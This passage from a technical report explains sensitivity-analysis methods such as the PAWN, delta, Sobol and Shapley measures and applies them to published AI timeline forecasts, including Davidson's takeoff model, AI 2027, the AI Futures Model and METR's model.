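The reciprocal, 1/T, is zero for a milestone that never comes and almost zero for a very distant one. In the original example with a 10 percent chance of stalling, the first-order indices of 1/T are 0.34 for G, 0.15 for p, 0.16 for k and 0.16 for stalling. But 1/T gives early dates a lot of weight. The difference between one and two years counts five times as much as the difference between five and ten.

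The probability of reaching the milestone by a given date is probably the easiest alternative to explain. A forecast that never reaches the milestone counts as a "no", and the deadline is the only cutoff needed. With a three-year deadline, stalling has a first-order index of only 0.05, because most forecasts miss the deadline even if progress continues.

### Comparing whole distributions

Another solution is to measure how much the whole distribution of the output changes when the forecaster learns an input. Borgonovo (2012), in *A New Uncertainty Importance Measure*, introduces an indicator of this kind, delta, which doesn't rely on the variance or any other single summary and also works for correlated inputs. If f(y) is the probability density of the output and f(y|X_i) is its density once the input is known, then

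δ_i = ½ × E[ ∫ |f(y) − f(y|X_i)| dy ]

The integral is the area between the two density curves. Half that area is 0 if learning the input's value doesn't change the output's distribution, and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. Delta is the average of this half-area over all the values the input might have.

The PAWN index, named after its developers Pianosi and Wagener, uses cumulative distributions instead. F(y) is the probability that the output is at most y. For each value of the input, the analyst finds the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative curves, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance:

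KS(x) = max over y of |F(y) − F(y|X_i = x)|

The index is the mean, median or maximum of these distances over the input's values. *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model* (2024) uses the mean.

In the three-factor example, the distance for k is largest at 4.3 years. The probability of reaching the milestone by then is 57 percent if k is unknown, 80 percent with a speed-up and 34 percent without one. The last two probabilities each differ from the first by about 0.23, so the PAWN index of k is about 0.23. Delta is also 0.23, because the density curves cross only once. If they crossed more often, delta could be higher than the mean PAWN index but never lower. The mean PAWN indices of G and p are about 0.28 and 0.19, so the ranking is the same as for the first-order indices. These indices are not shares of a total, so they don't have to add up to 1.

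The distance between cumulative curves can be calculated even when some outcomes are "never". With a 10 percent chance that progress stalls, the cumulative curve levels off at 0.9 instead of 1. Learning that progress won't stall moves the curve by at most 0.1, while learning that it will stall moves it by up to 0.9. The mean distance, weighted by probability, is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.18, and doesn't depend on a cutoff. But the median distance is 0.1 and the maximum is 0.9, so the importance of stalling still depends on how the analyst summarises the distances.

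Whether these measures rank inputs differently from the variance-based indices depends on the model. For the stock-order formula, delta and the variance-based indices rank the three inputs in the same order. *Measuring Uncertainty Importance* (Borgonovo, 2006) reports numerical tests in which the two approaches agreed on which inputs had no influence but ranked the most important ones differently. A forecaster who only wants to drop irrelevant inputs may therefore not need both.

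According to the SAFE Toolbox documentation, distribution-based methods such as PAWN can be preferable when the output is highly skewed or has several peaks, and analysts can focus PAWN on part of the output, such as extreme values. The first version of PAWN needed specially designed samples. *Distribution-based sensitivity analysis from a generic input-output sample* removed this requirement, so a forecaster can now calculate the PAWN index from existing Monte Carlo runs. *Fighting the Curse of Sparsity* (Plischke and Borgonovo, 2020) also uses cumulative distributions to estimate sensitivity measures for models whose output spans orders of magnitude, such as forecasts that range from one year to several centuries.

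A finite sample gives a positive distance even for an irrelevant input. To account for this, *An evaluation of empirical equations for assessing local scour around bridge piers* (2026) compares each PAWN index with that of a dummy input, estimated by resampling the outputs. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) examines how much the index depends on choices in its calculation, such as the number of runs, the number of conditioning values and the use of the mean, median or maximum. These choices interact, which makes their effect hard to control. PAWN may also fail to distinguish an input that matters only through interactions from one that doesn't matter at all. Neither delta nor PAWN divides the output's uncertainty into separate effects and interactions, so they are better as a check on Sobol indices than as a replacement.

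### Two forecasters, one model

Suppose a second forecaster uses the same equation but is more confident about the gap, putting it between 5 and 7 orders of magnitude instead of between 2 and 10. The average forecast is still 4.5 years, but the first-order index of G falls from 0.39 to 0.04, and the index of k rises from 0.29 to 0.52. So the first forecaster should start by studying the gap, while the second should start with the effect of AI-run research.

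Neither forecaster has made a mistake, because an index measures how much of a particular forecaster's uncertainty comes from an input, and so depends on what that forecaster already knows. The second forecaster's index for G is low, but each additional order of magnitude in the gap still delays the date by nine months on average.

Other changes to the distributions also affect the ranking:

| Change to the original example | S for G | S for p | S for k | Standard deviation (years) |
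|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 2.8 |
| G from 5 to 7 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 2.1 |
| G from 6 to 14 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 3.9 |
| 10% chance of a speed-up | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| 90% chance of a speed-up | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.9 |

In the third row, the range of G is as wide as before, but the milestone is further away. G drops to last place because its uncertainty is now smaller relative to its mean, and because a larger gap makes the uncertainty about p and k matter more. In the last two rows, the forecaster is fairly sure either that the speed-up will happen or that it won't, and the index for k is lower than it is with even odds.

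Sensitivity rankings depend on the ranges assumed for the inputs, and in AI forecasts those ranges rest heavily on judgment. A wide range might mean that an input is hard to estimate, or just that the forecaster spent less time on it. Forecasters who are overconfident about an input will set its range too narrow. They will then underestimate its importance and turn their attention away from the assumption they most need to check.

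### Testing the ranking against other distributions

A forecaster can often see the effect of a different distribution without running the model again, by reweighting the existing runs and recalculating the indices. For example, to reduce the chance of a speed-up from 50 to 10 percent, they can weight each run with a speed-up by 0.1 / 0.5, or 0.2, and each run without one by 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8. This works only for values covered by the existing runs. If no run had a gap above 10, reweighting cannot show what happens at 14.

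The forecaster still has to choose which distributions to try. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, automate this choice by looking for the distributions that would change an index most. They divide each input's range into intervals and calculate the derivative of the index with respect to the distribution, which is how quickly the index changes as probability moves into or out of each interval. They then shift the distributions in the direction that raises or lowers the index fastest, and reweight the existing runs to get the new indices.

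Large shifts give a few runs most of the weight, which makes the estimates noisy. Hart and Gremaud therefore reject any shift that increases the standard deviation of the estimates by more than a set factor, and suggest 1.5. When forecasters are unsure how wide to make a range, Hart and Gremaud recommend starting with a wide one, giving more probability to values near the best guess, and then testing how robust the indices are.

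They tried the method on a model of how a contaminant spreads, with nine inputs that each varied by up to 30 percent in either direction. Source strength had the highest total-order index when all the distributions were uniform. The change in distributions that lowered this index most moved source strength to fifth place, even though every input stayed within its original range. Three other inputs had little influence under every distribution tested, so the analyst could be more confident about which inputs to ignore than about which one ranked first.

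The shift that produced fifth place was the worst one the search found, so it doesn't show that fifth place is likely. A forecaster should check whether anyone might reasonably believe the altered distributions. The method also requires a bounded output, so a forecaster whose model can return "never" must first switch to one of the other outputs.

Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, describe a version that changes the joint distribution of all the inputs, so the inputs can become correlated. They recommend it when the analyst assumed independence only for lack of better information. Because correlation often lowers all the total-order indices together, they also track each index as a share of the sum of all the indices. If the indices change but the shares don't, the ranking is still reliable. In a test on the Lorenz equations, a simplified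 model of atmospheric convection, two of the six inputs were clearly the most influential, but which of the two ranked first was uncertain.

### Correlated inputs

Correlation between inputs is an issue for the AI Futures Model and METR's model, two AI forecasts in the next section. Its effect on Sobol indices is easiest to see in a simple sum,

Y = X₁ + X₂

where both inputs are normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ. The variance of Y is 2 + 2ρ. From the formulas in Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, the indices are the same for both inputs:

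S = (1 + ρ)² / (2 + 2ρ) = (1 + ρ) / 2

ST = (1 − ρ²) / (2 + 2ρ) = (1 − ρ) / 2

Without correlation, each input's first-order index (S) and total-order index (ST) are both 0.5. With a correlation of 0.8, S is 0.9 and ST is 0.1. The first-order indices then add up to 1.8 and the total-order indices to 0.2, so neither set shows how the variance divides between the inputs.

S is high because learning X₁ also reveals a lot about X₂. If X₁ is one unit above its mean, the forecaster expects X₂ to be 0.8 units above its own mean, so the expected value of Y rises by 1.8. ST is low because most of X₁ is predictable once the forecaster knows X₂, and only the unpredictable part still causes uncertainty.

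With a correlation of −0.8, the values swap, so S is 0.1 and ST is 0.9. If the inputs were independent, a gap this large would indicate strong interactions, but a plain sum has none. The difference between ST and S therefore no longer measures interactions when inputs are correlated.

When inputs are correlated, S is still the share of the variance that the forecaster can expect to remove by learning an input, including what it reveals about the others. An ST of zero still means that the input isn't needed if the others are known, but it may not be safe to fix several such inputs at once. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) points out that in a sum of two perfectly correlated inputs, both have an ST of zero because each makes the other redundant. Fixing both would remove all the variance.

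In the three-factor example, a speed-up might be more likely if progress is fast. Suppose its probability is 80 percent when p is below 1 and 20 percent when p is above 1. The overall chance of a speed-up is still 50 percent, and each input has the same distribution as before.

| Input | S, independent | ST, independent | S, correlated | ST, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
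| p | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| k | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.17 |

The gap now has the lowest S but the highest ST. Learning p or k is more useful than before because each gives information about the other. The variance of T rises from 7.74 to 10.31 because slow progress and the lack of a speed-up now tend to occur together. An analyst who assumed independence would get the ranking wrong and make the forecast too narrow.

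Correlation also breaks the standard estimation method, because replacing one column of sample A with the matching column from B combines values that may rarely or never occur together. Owen and Prieur give an extreme case in which two inputs can only take the values (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). If the first input is 1, the second can't change. Binning still gives valid estimates of S because it uses only combinations that the simulation drew.

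### Shapley effects

Owen and Prieur note that one extension of Sobol's decomposition to correlated inputs can give an input negative importance, which would rank it below an input that has no effect. They argue instead for the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members.

In sensitivity analysis, the inputs are the team and the variance of the output is what they divide. Imagine that the forecaster learns the inputs one after another. Each input receives credit for the share of the variance that disappears, on average, when its turn comes. An input's Shapley effect is the mean of this credit over all possible orders:

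Sh_i = average over all orders of [V(A and i) − V(A)] / Var(Y)

where A is the set of inputs already known when i's turn comes, and V(A) = Var(E[Y|A]) is the variance they explain.

In the sum with a correlation of 0.8, whichever input comes first receives 0.9 and the other 0.1. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so both Shapley effects are 0.5. In the correlated version of the three-factor example, the effects are 0.37 for G, 0.30 for p and 0.32 for k, which add up to 1 apart from rounding.

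Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, so they can be shown in a pie chart. For independent inputs, they divide each interaction equally among the inputs involved, and therefore lie between S and ST. In the original example they are 0.43, 0.25 and 0.33. When inputs are correlated, the effects often still lie between the two indices, but Iooss and Prieur found an exception in the model Y = X₁ + X₂X₃. If all variances are equal and the correlation between X₁ and X₃ is between about 0.65 and 0.77, the Shapley effect of X₃ is higher than both its S and its ST.

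The main practical difficulty is the amount of computation, because an exact calculation needs the explained variance for every possible group of inputs. There are as many groups as Sobol indices, which means more than eight billion for 33 inputs. Analysts can instead average over a random selection of orderings of the inputs, but they still need to sample some inputs conditional on the values of others, which can be difficult if the correlations are complicated.

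Iooss and Prieur used an emulator to reduce the number of model runs. For a standard test function with three inputs, estimating the effects took about 82,000 evaluations, but an emulator fitted to 200 runs gave satisfactory results. Accuracy fell quickly when they fitted it to 100 or 50 runs.

A more basic objection is that an input can have a positive Shapley effect without appearing in the model. Suppose the forecast depends only on the pace of algorithmic progress, X₁, which has a correlation of 0.8 with the number of AI papers published each year, X₂. The Shapley effect of X₂ is then 0.8² / 2, or 0.32. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) calls this "Shapley's joke".

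Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose of the analysis. The number of papers has an S of 0.64, so counting them would reduce the variance of the forecast by 64 percent, and counting papers is easier than measuring algorithmic progress. It has an ST of 0, so a forecaster who knows X₁ can ignore it. S therefore helps a forecaster decide what to measure and ST helps decide what to ignore, but the Shapley effect of 0.32 doesn't help with either decision.

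Redundant inputs also reduce one another's measured importance. Cho and Joseph describe a model in which all the inputs are perfectly correlated but only two appear in the equation. With ten inputs, each has a Shapley effect of 0.1. A forecaster could therefore make an important assumption look minor by adding several inputs that measure nearly the same thing.

Herin and colleagues propose proportional marginal effects as an alternative to Shapley effects. These also add up to 1, but they give some orders of the inputs more weight than others, so an input absent from the equation receives zero. Cho and Joseph compare the two measures on the sum X₁ + X₂ + 0.001X₃, where X₃ has a correlation of 0.9 with X₁. The Shapley effect of X₃ is 0.20, while its proportional marginal effect is 0.0000005. Calculating the effects exactly again involves every group of inputs, so Cho and Joseph first discard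 the inputs that seem inactive and divide the variance among the rest.

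## What published AI forecasts turn out to depend on

Forecasters who published four models of AI progress between 2023 and 2026 explored them with simpler tools than Shapley effects. They changed one input at a time, compared a few scenarios, or plotted the median date against each input. In all four models, as in the three-factor example, AI has some distance left to cover, covers it at some speed, and can raise that speed through its own research. But the models measure the distance differently, and their forecasts depend on different inputs.

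### Davidson's Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, estimates how long it will take to get from AI that can readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them. Davidson calls this interval takeoff, and he calls AI that can do virtually all cognitive tasks artificial general intelligence (AGI). He weights each task by how much people earned from doing it in 2020.

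Davidson's Full Takeoff Model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run, which grows with spending on chips, the computation each dollar buys and the efficiency of algorithms. AI takes over a task once the largest training run is big enough and developers can run enough copies to replace everyone who does that work. Each automated task makes spending grow faster and chips and algorithms improve faster, which allows AI to take over more tasks. Davidson estimates that this feedback outweighs the growth of human investment in hardware and software research once AI does about 25 percent of cognitive tasks. For spending on chips, he puts the threshold at about 45 percent.

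The model's equation for world output, Y, shows how much a local analysis would depend on its baseline:

Y = K^0.5 × L^(0.5(1 − f)) × C^(0.5f)

Here K is physical capital, L is human labour, C is the effective compute used to produce goods and services, and f is the share of cognitive tasks that AI does. The elasticity of output with respect to C is 0.5f. Doubling C raises output by about 4 percent when f = 0.1 and by 41 percent when f = 1. A local analysis with a baseline close to the present would suggest that compute hardly affects output, even though the model predicts that it will have a large effect later.

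A central input is the effective FLOP gap (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer), which is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AGI to that needed to train AI that can do 20 percent of tasks. Davidson's best guess in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* is 10,000.

The research organisation Epoch AI programmed the model and built a website where readers can change its inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls its own analysis of which parameters matter "superficial". In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer of Davidson's report says the sensitivity analysis changed one input while keeping the others at their default values. The reviewer considers the gap probably the most important input. The reviewer also found the results very sensitive to how far developers can save on training by letting a system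 compute for longer on each task, a trade-off that Davidson had disabled by default.

A simplified calculation shows why the gap matters so much, and what single changes miss. Davidson divided the gap by the number of orders of magnitude that effective compute gains per year. His tentative median estimates were a gap of 3.5 and a speed of 1.3. His aggressive estimates were 1 and 2, and his conservative ones were 8 and 0.5. Combining them in every possible way gives these lengths of takeoff, in years:

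| Gap (orders of magnitude) | Speed 2 per year | Speed 1.3 per year | Speed 0.5 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 6.2 | 16 |

Starting from the medians, the conservative gap adds about 3.5 years and the conservative speed adds 4.3. Together they add 13.3 years, far more than the sum of the separate effects. On a tornado chart the two inputs have almost equal swings, 5.4 years for the gap and 5.3 for the speed. On a logarithmic scale the gap has a clearly larger swing, because its range covers a factor of eight and the speed's covers only a factor of four.

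### Why a narrower gap can delay AGI

A narrower gap shortens takeoff, but in Davidson's model it also delays AGI. The reviewer found this so counterintuitive that they asked Davidson to point it out wherever it came up.

The reason is that Davidson keeps the effective compute needed for AGI fixed. If the gap is narrow, AI can't do 20 percent of tasks until it is already close to AGI, so it has little time to speed up its own development. Suppose AGI is 12 orders of magnitude away, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude per year until AI can do 20 percent of tasks and by two per year after that. With a gap of g, takeoff lasts g / 2 years, and the time until AGI is

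(12 − g) + g / 2 = 12 − g / 2

A wider gap therefore brings AGI closer. But a forecaster could also keep the requirement for 20 percent automation fixed, say at eight orders of magnitude, and let the requirement for AGI change with the gap. The time until AGI is then 8 + g / 2, and a wider gap delays it:

| Gap | Takeoff (years) | Years until AGI, AGI requirement fixed | Years until AGI, 20% requirement fixed |
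|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Although the figures are invented, the change of direction is real. The meaning of "changing one input and holding the rest constant" depends on which quantities the modeller chose as inputs. For example, someone who learns that the last tasks are harder to automate than expected, but learns nothing new about the first 20 percent, has to change two of Davidson's inputs together.

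Even that has a side effect, because the code calculates the requirements for small shares of tasks from the gap. Widening the gap therefore also spreads out the requirements below 20 percent. If the AGI requirement rises from 10^36 to 10^39 operations and the gap from 10^4 to 10^7, the requirement for 20 percent automation stays at 10^32, but the requirement for 5 percent falls to about a twelfth of its earlier value. The model assumes that investors increase their spending once AI can do 6 percent of tasks, which then happens about two and a half years earlier. A forecaster who became more pessimistic about the hardest tasks would therefore also get earlier automation of the easiest ones, probably without intending it.

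### What 10,000 samples could show

The reviewer asked Davidson for a different sensitivity analysis. It would average the effect of each input over the possible values of the others, as Morris's method does, and then do the same for each pair of inputs to find interactions. The reviewer also asked for the correlation between each input and the results across the Monte Carlo runs, which requires no new runs.

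Epoch AI has already done those runs, using 10,000 samples of the inputs, and considers this simulation especially important because it summarises the most plausible scenarios under the model. The median date for AGI is 2043. Takeoff lasts 2.9 years in the median case, and between 0.8 and 12.5 years in 80 percent of runs. Sorting the 10,000 runs into 50 bins by one input would estimate that input's first-order index with an upward bias of at most 0.005.

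The length of takeoff and the date of AGI would be difficult outputs to use, though. Only 89 percent of the runs automate the whole economy before 2100, so the variance of either output depends on how the analyst treats the other 11 percent. A yes-or-no output such as "AGI by 2040" avoids the problem.

With Davidson's settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and updating the model to reflect this moves the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The equations are the same, so the faster progress in compute and algorithms accounts for the shift of roughly a decade. Since both changed together, the new date doesn't show how much each contributed.

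Epoch AI's later model of AI and the economy, GATE (2025), predicts AGI in 2034 with its median inputs. Epoch AI says GATE's predictions depend on both the equations and the parameter values, and trusts the general patterns more than the numbers. It also warns that results become unreliable for some parameter values, because the program that solves the model may make optimisation errors. A global sensitivity analysis of GATE would need to check for these errors, because random samples can easily include those parameter values.

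### The AI 2027 timelines model

AI 2027 is a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published in April 2025 together with the forecasts behind it. Its timelines model predicts when a superhuman coder will arrive, an AI that programs at least as well as a leading developer's best engineers, and much faster. One version of the model extends the trend in time horizons until they are long enough for a superhuman coder, and allows for AI speeding up its own development.

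The forecasters thought the trend might be superexponential, with each doubling of the time horizon taking less time than the one before. With all other inputs at their medians, the model gives January 2027 if growth is superexponential and September 2028, 20 months later, if it is exponential.

The blogger titotal objected that a curve of this kind reaches an infinite time horizon within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. The mathematics is short. If the first doubling takes d months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, n doublings take

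d × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

months. With r = 0.9, this can never exceed 10d, however many doublings remain. In the hypothetical case from the beginning of this report, the milestone needs a horizon of 128 hours and the first doubling takes six months. The years until the milestone are then:

| Time horizon today | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes six months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
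|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 6 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 minute | 12.9 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| 1 second | 18.8 | 9.4 | 4.3 |

An AI that can only do one-second tasks would reach the milestone less than two years after one that can do two-hour tasks. Under exponential growth, the difference would be more than six years.

The growth assumption interacts with today's time horizon and largely determines whether present capabilities matter to the forecast. If the baseline is superexponential, today's time horizon has a short bar on a tornado chart, and a reader might conclude that it doesn't need to be measured accurately. The bar is more than three times as long with an exponential baseline.

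The forecasters defended superexponential growth on theoretical grounds: they expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would require the time horizon to become infinite at some finite date. That is a reason to expect the trend to bend upwards at some point, but it doesn't show that the bend has already begun, or that each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the one before rather than 2 percent less.

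They accepted several of titotal's criticisms and awarded $500 for them. One was that the "exponential" case still had superexponential growth once AI began to speed up its own development. The 20-month difference between the two cases is therefore the effect of removing only one of two sources of acceleration. A forecaster who doubts both would get a date later than September 2028.

Another criticism concerned the second version of the model, which starts from the date when AI reaches a very high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The forecasters had fitted a curve to past scores and then adjusted the result for other factors, and they agreed that they should have explained this more clearly. They also agreed that this version might be better without RE-Bench. Titotal still considered the model too complicated, but the forecasters preferred to include their best guess about every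 relevant factor.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the same group, the AI Futures Project, replaced this model with one that has 33 inputs. With each input set to its median, the new model predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because AI speeds up research less in the new model before that point. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI developer's whole coding staff.

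The model again starts from the trend in time horizons. The forecasters choose the horizon an Automated Coder would need, with a median of about 125 years of human work, and convert it into the amount of effective compute required. They then simulate how quickly effective compute grows as developers add chips and researchers and as AI takes over more of the coding. The AI Futures Project says only some of the values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses.

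The forecasters published what they call a basic sensitivity analysis. They gave the five inputs with the greatest effect on their results the main sliders on the model's website. Different inputs matter for different outputs:

| Output | Inputs with a large effect |
|---|---|
| Time until the Automated Coder | Whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier; the present doubling time; the horizon an Automated Coder needs |
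| Time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence | How quickly AI's research taste improves |

Research taste is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. It matters little for the first output because, in the model, progress to the Automated Coder comes mainly from better coding and more compute. After that, coding stops being the main constraint, and progress depends more on whether AI chooses good experiments. Research taste is therefore the most important input for the second output, which the ranking for the first output alone would not show.

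Several other inputs can stretch the second period beyond six and a half years. One is the rate of research progress if coding labour were unlimited. It has a large effect mainly because the forecasters are so uncertain about it. Their 90 percent interval runs from 2 to 201.

### From 2028 to 2049

The doubling difficulty growth factor controls whether doublings get easier. It plays the role of r in the formula above, except that the model measures the difficulty of each doubling in effective compute instead of months. A value of 1 means exponential growth in the time horizon, and values below 1 mean superexponential growth. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, Thomas Kwa reports that this factor alone could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa works at METR, which measures the time horizons the model relies on.

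The 21-year range from varying this one input depends on the values of the other 32. The 2049 date seems to correspond to a factor of 1, meaning exponential growth. When Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's authors, set growth to exponential and used his own values for the other inputs, the Automated Coder arrived in 2034 instead of 2029. The same growth setting can therefore apparently give dates 15 years apart, 2034 and 2049, depending on the other inputs.

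The length of the bar also depends partly on where the forecasters set the upper end. The model accepts factors above 1, which make each doubling harder than the last and can push the date as far into the future as the user likes.

Kokotajlo tried one more combination. Time horizons had recently been doubling about every four months, and with this faster pace even exponential growth gave an Automated Coder in 2030. His three results, and the one he didn't report, form a small table:

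| | Kokotajlo's usual doubling time | Four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential growth | 2029 | not reported |
| Exponential growth | 2034 | 2030 |

With exponential growth, the faster pace brings the date forward by four years. If the two inputs didn't interact, it would do the same with superexponential growth, and the missing date would be 2025. But Kokotajlo published these results on 30 December 2025, when no Automated Coder existed. The faster pace must therefore save less time when growth is superexponential, so the two inputs interact. The check described earlier needed one extra run, but here we can rule out additivity without it.

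The horizon required for an Automated Coder probably interacts with the growth factor in the same way. Lowering the requirement from 125 years to one year removes about seven doublings. If every doubling takes six months, the forecast date moves three and a half years earlier. If the first doubling takes six months, each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and the original requirement was 18 doublings away, the date moves only about ten months earlier, because the last doublings are the quickest. Disagreement about the requirement therefore matters much more to a forecaster who expects exponential growth.

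Kokotajlo doubted that he should have held the other inputs fixed. If growth is exponential, he would interpret long time horizons differently and might choose a different requirement for the Automated Coder. The growth factor and the doubling time are also linked, because the faster doublings in recent data might be the start of a superexponential curve or just a temporary speedup. He leaned towards a temporary speedup because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, and developers had begun to expand reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error, at a rate they couldn't maintain. Combining a four-month doubling time with strongly superexponential growth might therefore count the same evidence twice.

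The simulations include some correlation between inputs, in particular between those that determine how quickly coding improves and those that determine how quickly research taste improves, so runs in which coding is automated early also tend to reach superintelligence quickly afterwards. Because of these correlations, Sobol indices for this model would need careful interpretation.

Kwa also argued that if AI did at most 20 percent of researchers' work at the start of 2025 and roughly 40 percent a year later, automation was rising too steeply for a date as late as 2049, at the late end of the range. Eli Lifland, another of the model's authors, replied that there was too little evidence about how much AI helps researchers, or about the trend, to narrow the range much. Lifland's caution seems justified, since both percentages are estimates. But Kwa's argument shows that some combinations of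 inputs may be much less plausible than each input looks by itself.

Part of the published uncertainty comes from outside the model. The AI Futures Project reports that Lifland moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo added a year to his own median. Ranking the 33 inputs cannot account for these changes, and Lifland's 23-year adjustment to his 90th percentile is larger than the whole range Kwa attributed to the growth factor.

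### A smaller model from METR

Kwa found the AI Futures Model hard to understand and disliked how much it depended on time horizons. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters, which took him about 15 hours. It predicts when AI will do 99 percent of the work in AI research and development. Two equations describe the process:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

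S is the efficiency of AI software, and S′ is how fast it increases. L is the number of human researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so automating half the tasks doubles the human labour available for each remaining one. The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. It makes f equal one half when effective compute, C × S, reaches E, and f approaches 1 as effective compute grows further.

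Kwa gives ranges for five quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1/v | Slowness of automation | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| f in January 2026 | Share of tasks AI could already do | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| α / (α + ζ) | Labour's share in research progress | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| α + ζ | Combined returns to labour and compute | 0.8 to 1 |
| β | How quickly software improvements get harder | 0.3 to 1 |

Kwa draws the parameters independently from triangular distributions, which make values near the ends of each range unlikely. He gives no range for three other assumptions: that software efficiency was growing fivefold per year in January 2026, that the number of researchers doubles every year until 2029 and then grows by 10 percent a year, and that compute grows 2.6-fold per year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards.

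The median date for 99 percent automation is in 2032. Kwa plotted the median date against each input while the others varied over their distributions. High values of β and 1/v delay the milestone most, and the other inputs have modest effects.

A rough calculation shows why 1/v has so much influence. It sets how much effective compute must grow to raise automation from 50 to 73 percent. The required growth is 4.5-fold if 1/v is 1.5 and 67-fold if it is 4.2. Suppose AI starts at 37.5 percent automation, the midpoint of Kwa's range. To reach 99 percent, the natural logarithm of effective compute has to rise by 5.1 × 1/v. At the growth rates of January 2026, effective compute increases 13-fold per year, which raises its logarithm by 2.56. Reaching 99 percent then takes 3 years if 1/v is 1.5 and 8.4 years if it is 4.2.

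The starting level of automation matters much less. With 1/v at the middle of its range, starting from 50 percent instead of 25 percent shortens the time to the milestone from 6.3 years to 5.1. In either case, automation has to rise from 50 to 99 percent, which is most of the increase.

These estimates assume that growth stays constant, but software progress can speed up or slow down. Its growth rate, g, changes according to

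growth rate of g = αl + ζc − βg

where l is the growth rate of human labour per remaining task and c is the growth rate of compute. Faster growth in labour or compute raises g, and diminishing returns pull it down. If l and c stayed constant, g would settle at (αl + ζc) / β. With the other inputs at their midpoints and the growth rates of January 2026, software efficiency would settle at about 18-fold growth per year if β is 0.3, and 2.4-fold if β is 1. Every run starts at fivefold growth, so β determines whether progress later accelerates or slows.

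The same formula shows why labour's share matters so little, even though AI automates labour and doesn't directly add compute. Kwa explains that labour and compute both grow quickly, so it makes little difference which counts for more. At the midpoints, labour per remaining task grows about 2.8-fold per year, because the number of researchers doubles and automation lets them concentrate on fewer tasks. Compute grows 2.6-fold. Raising labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 changes αl + ζc by only about 2 percent, whereas moving β across its range changes the final growth rate by a factor of more than three.

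So labour's share is unimportant only while labour and compute grow at similar rates. If a chip shortage held compute constant while automation continued, the share would matter much more. Kwa's analysis can't show this interaction because compute follows the same path in every run.

### Reading Kwa's curves

The curves closely resemble the conditional-mean plots used to explain Sobol indices, but they show the median date, so a few runs with extremely late dates can't distort them. However, we can't calculate a first-order index from these medians, because that index requires the variance of the conditional mean.

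Comparing the heights of the curves can also mislead, because values near the ends of a triangular distribution are rare. Kwa reports that automation slowness pushes the median into 2036 only when it exceeds 3.6. If the distribution peaks in the middle of its range, only about 10 percent of runs have a value that high.

Kwa concludes that dates after 2036 would require both slow automation and strongly diminishing returns, since even a β of 0.9 by itself gives 2034. That seems slightly too strong, because when automation is slow enough for the median to reach 2036, about half of the runs finish later, and many of them probably have ordinary values of β. Plotting separate curves for low and high β would show how much the combination matters.

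None of the results for these four models is a Morris measure or a Sobol index. Both would be easy to compute for METR's model, which has short equations and only eight inputs. The AI Futures Model's website takes about a second to recalculate a forecast, so the standard design for 33 inputs would take the ten hours calculated earlier. The correlated inputs would probably be a bigger problem than the computing time.

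Better indices wouldn't make the ranges wide enough. Lifland found METR's model implausibly confident that 99 percent automation would come before 2040, and Kwa agreed that his own views were more uncertain than its output. In his note for METR, Kwa expects any reasonable model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress hits a wall or someone deliberately slows it. He describes a wall as including slower growth in compute and human labour from around 2030. The model slows the growth of both, but by the same amount in every run, so his curves can't show how much a more severe slowdown would delay the milestone.

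## Assumptions built into the structure of the model

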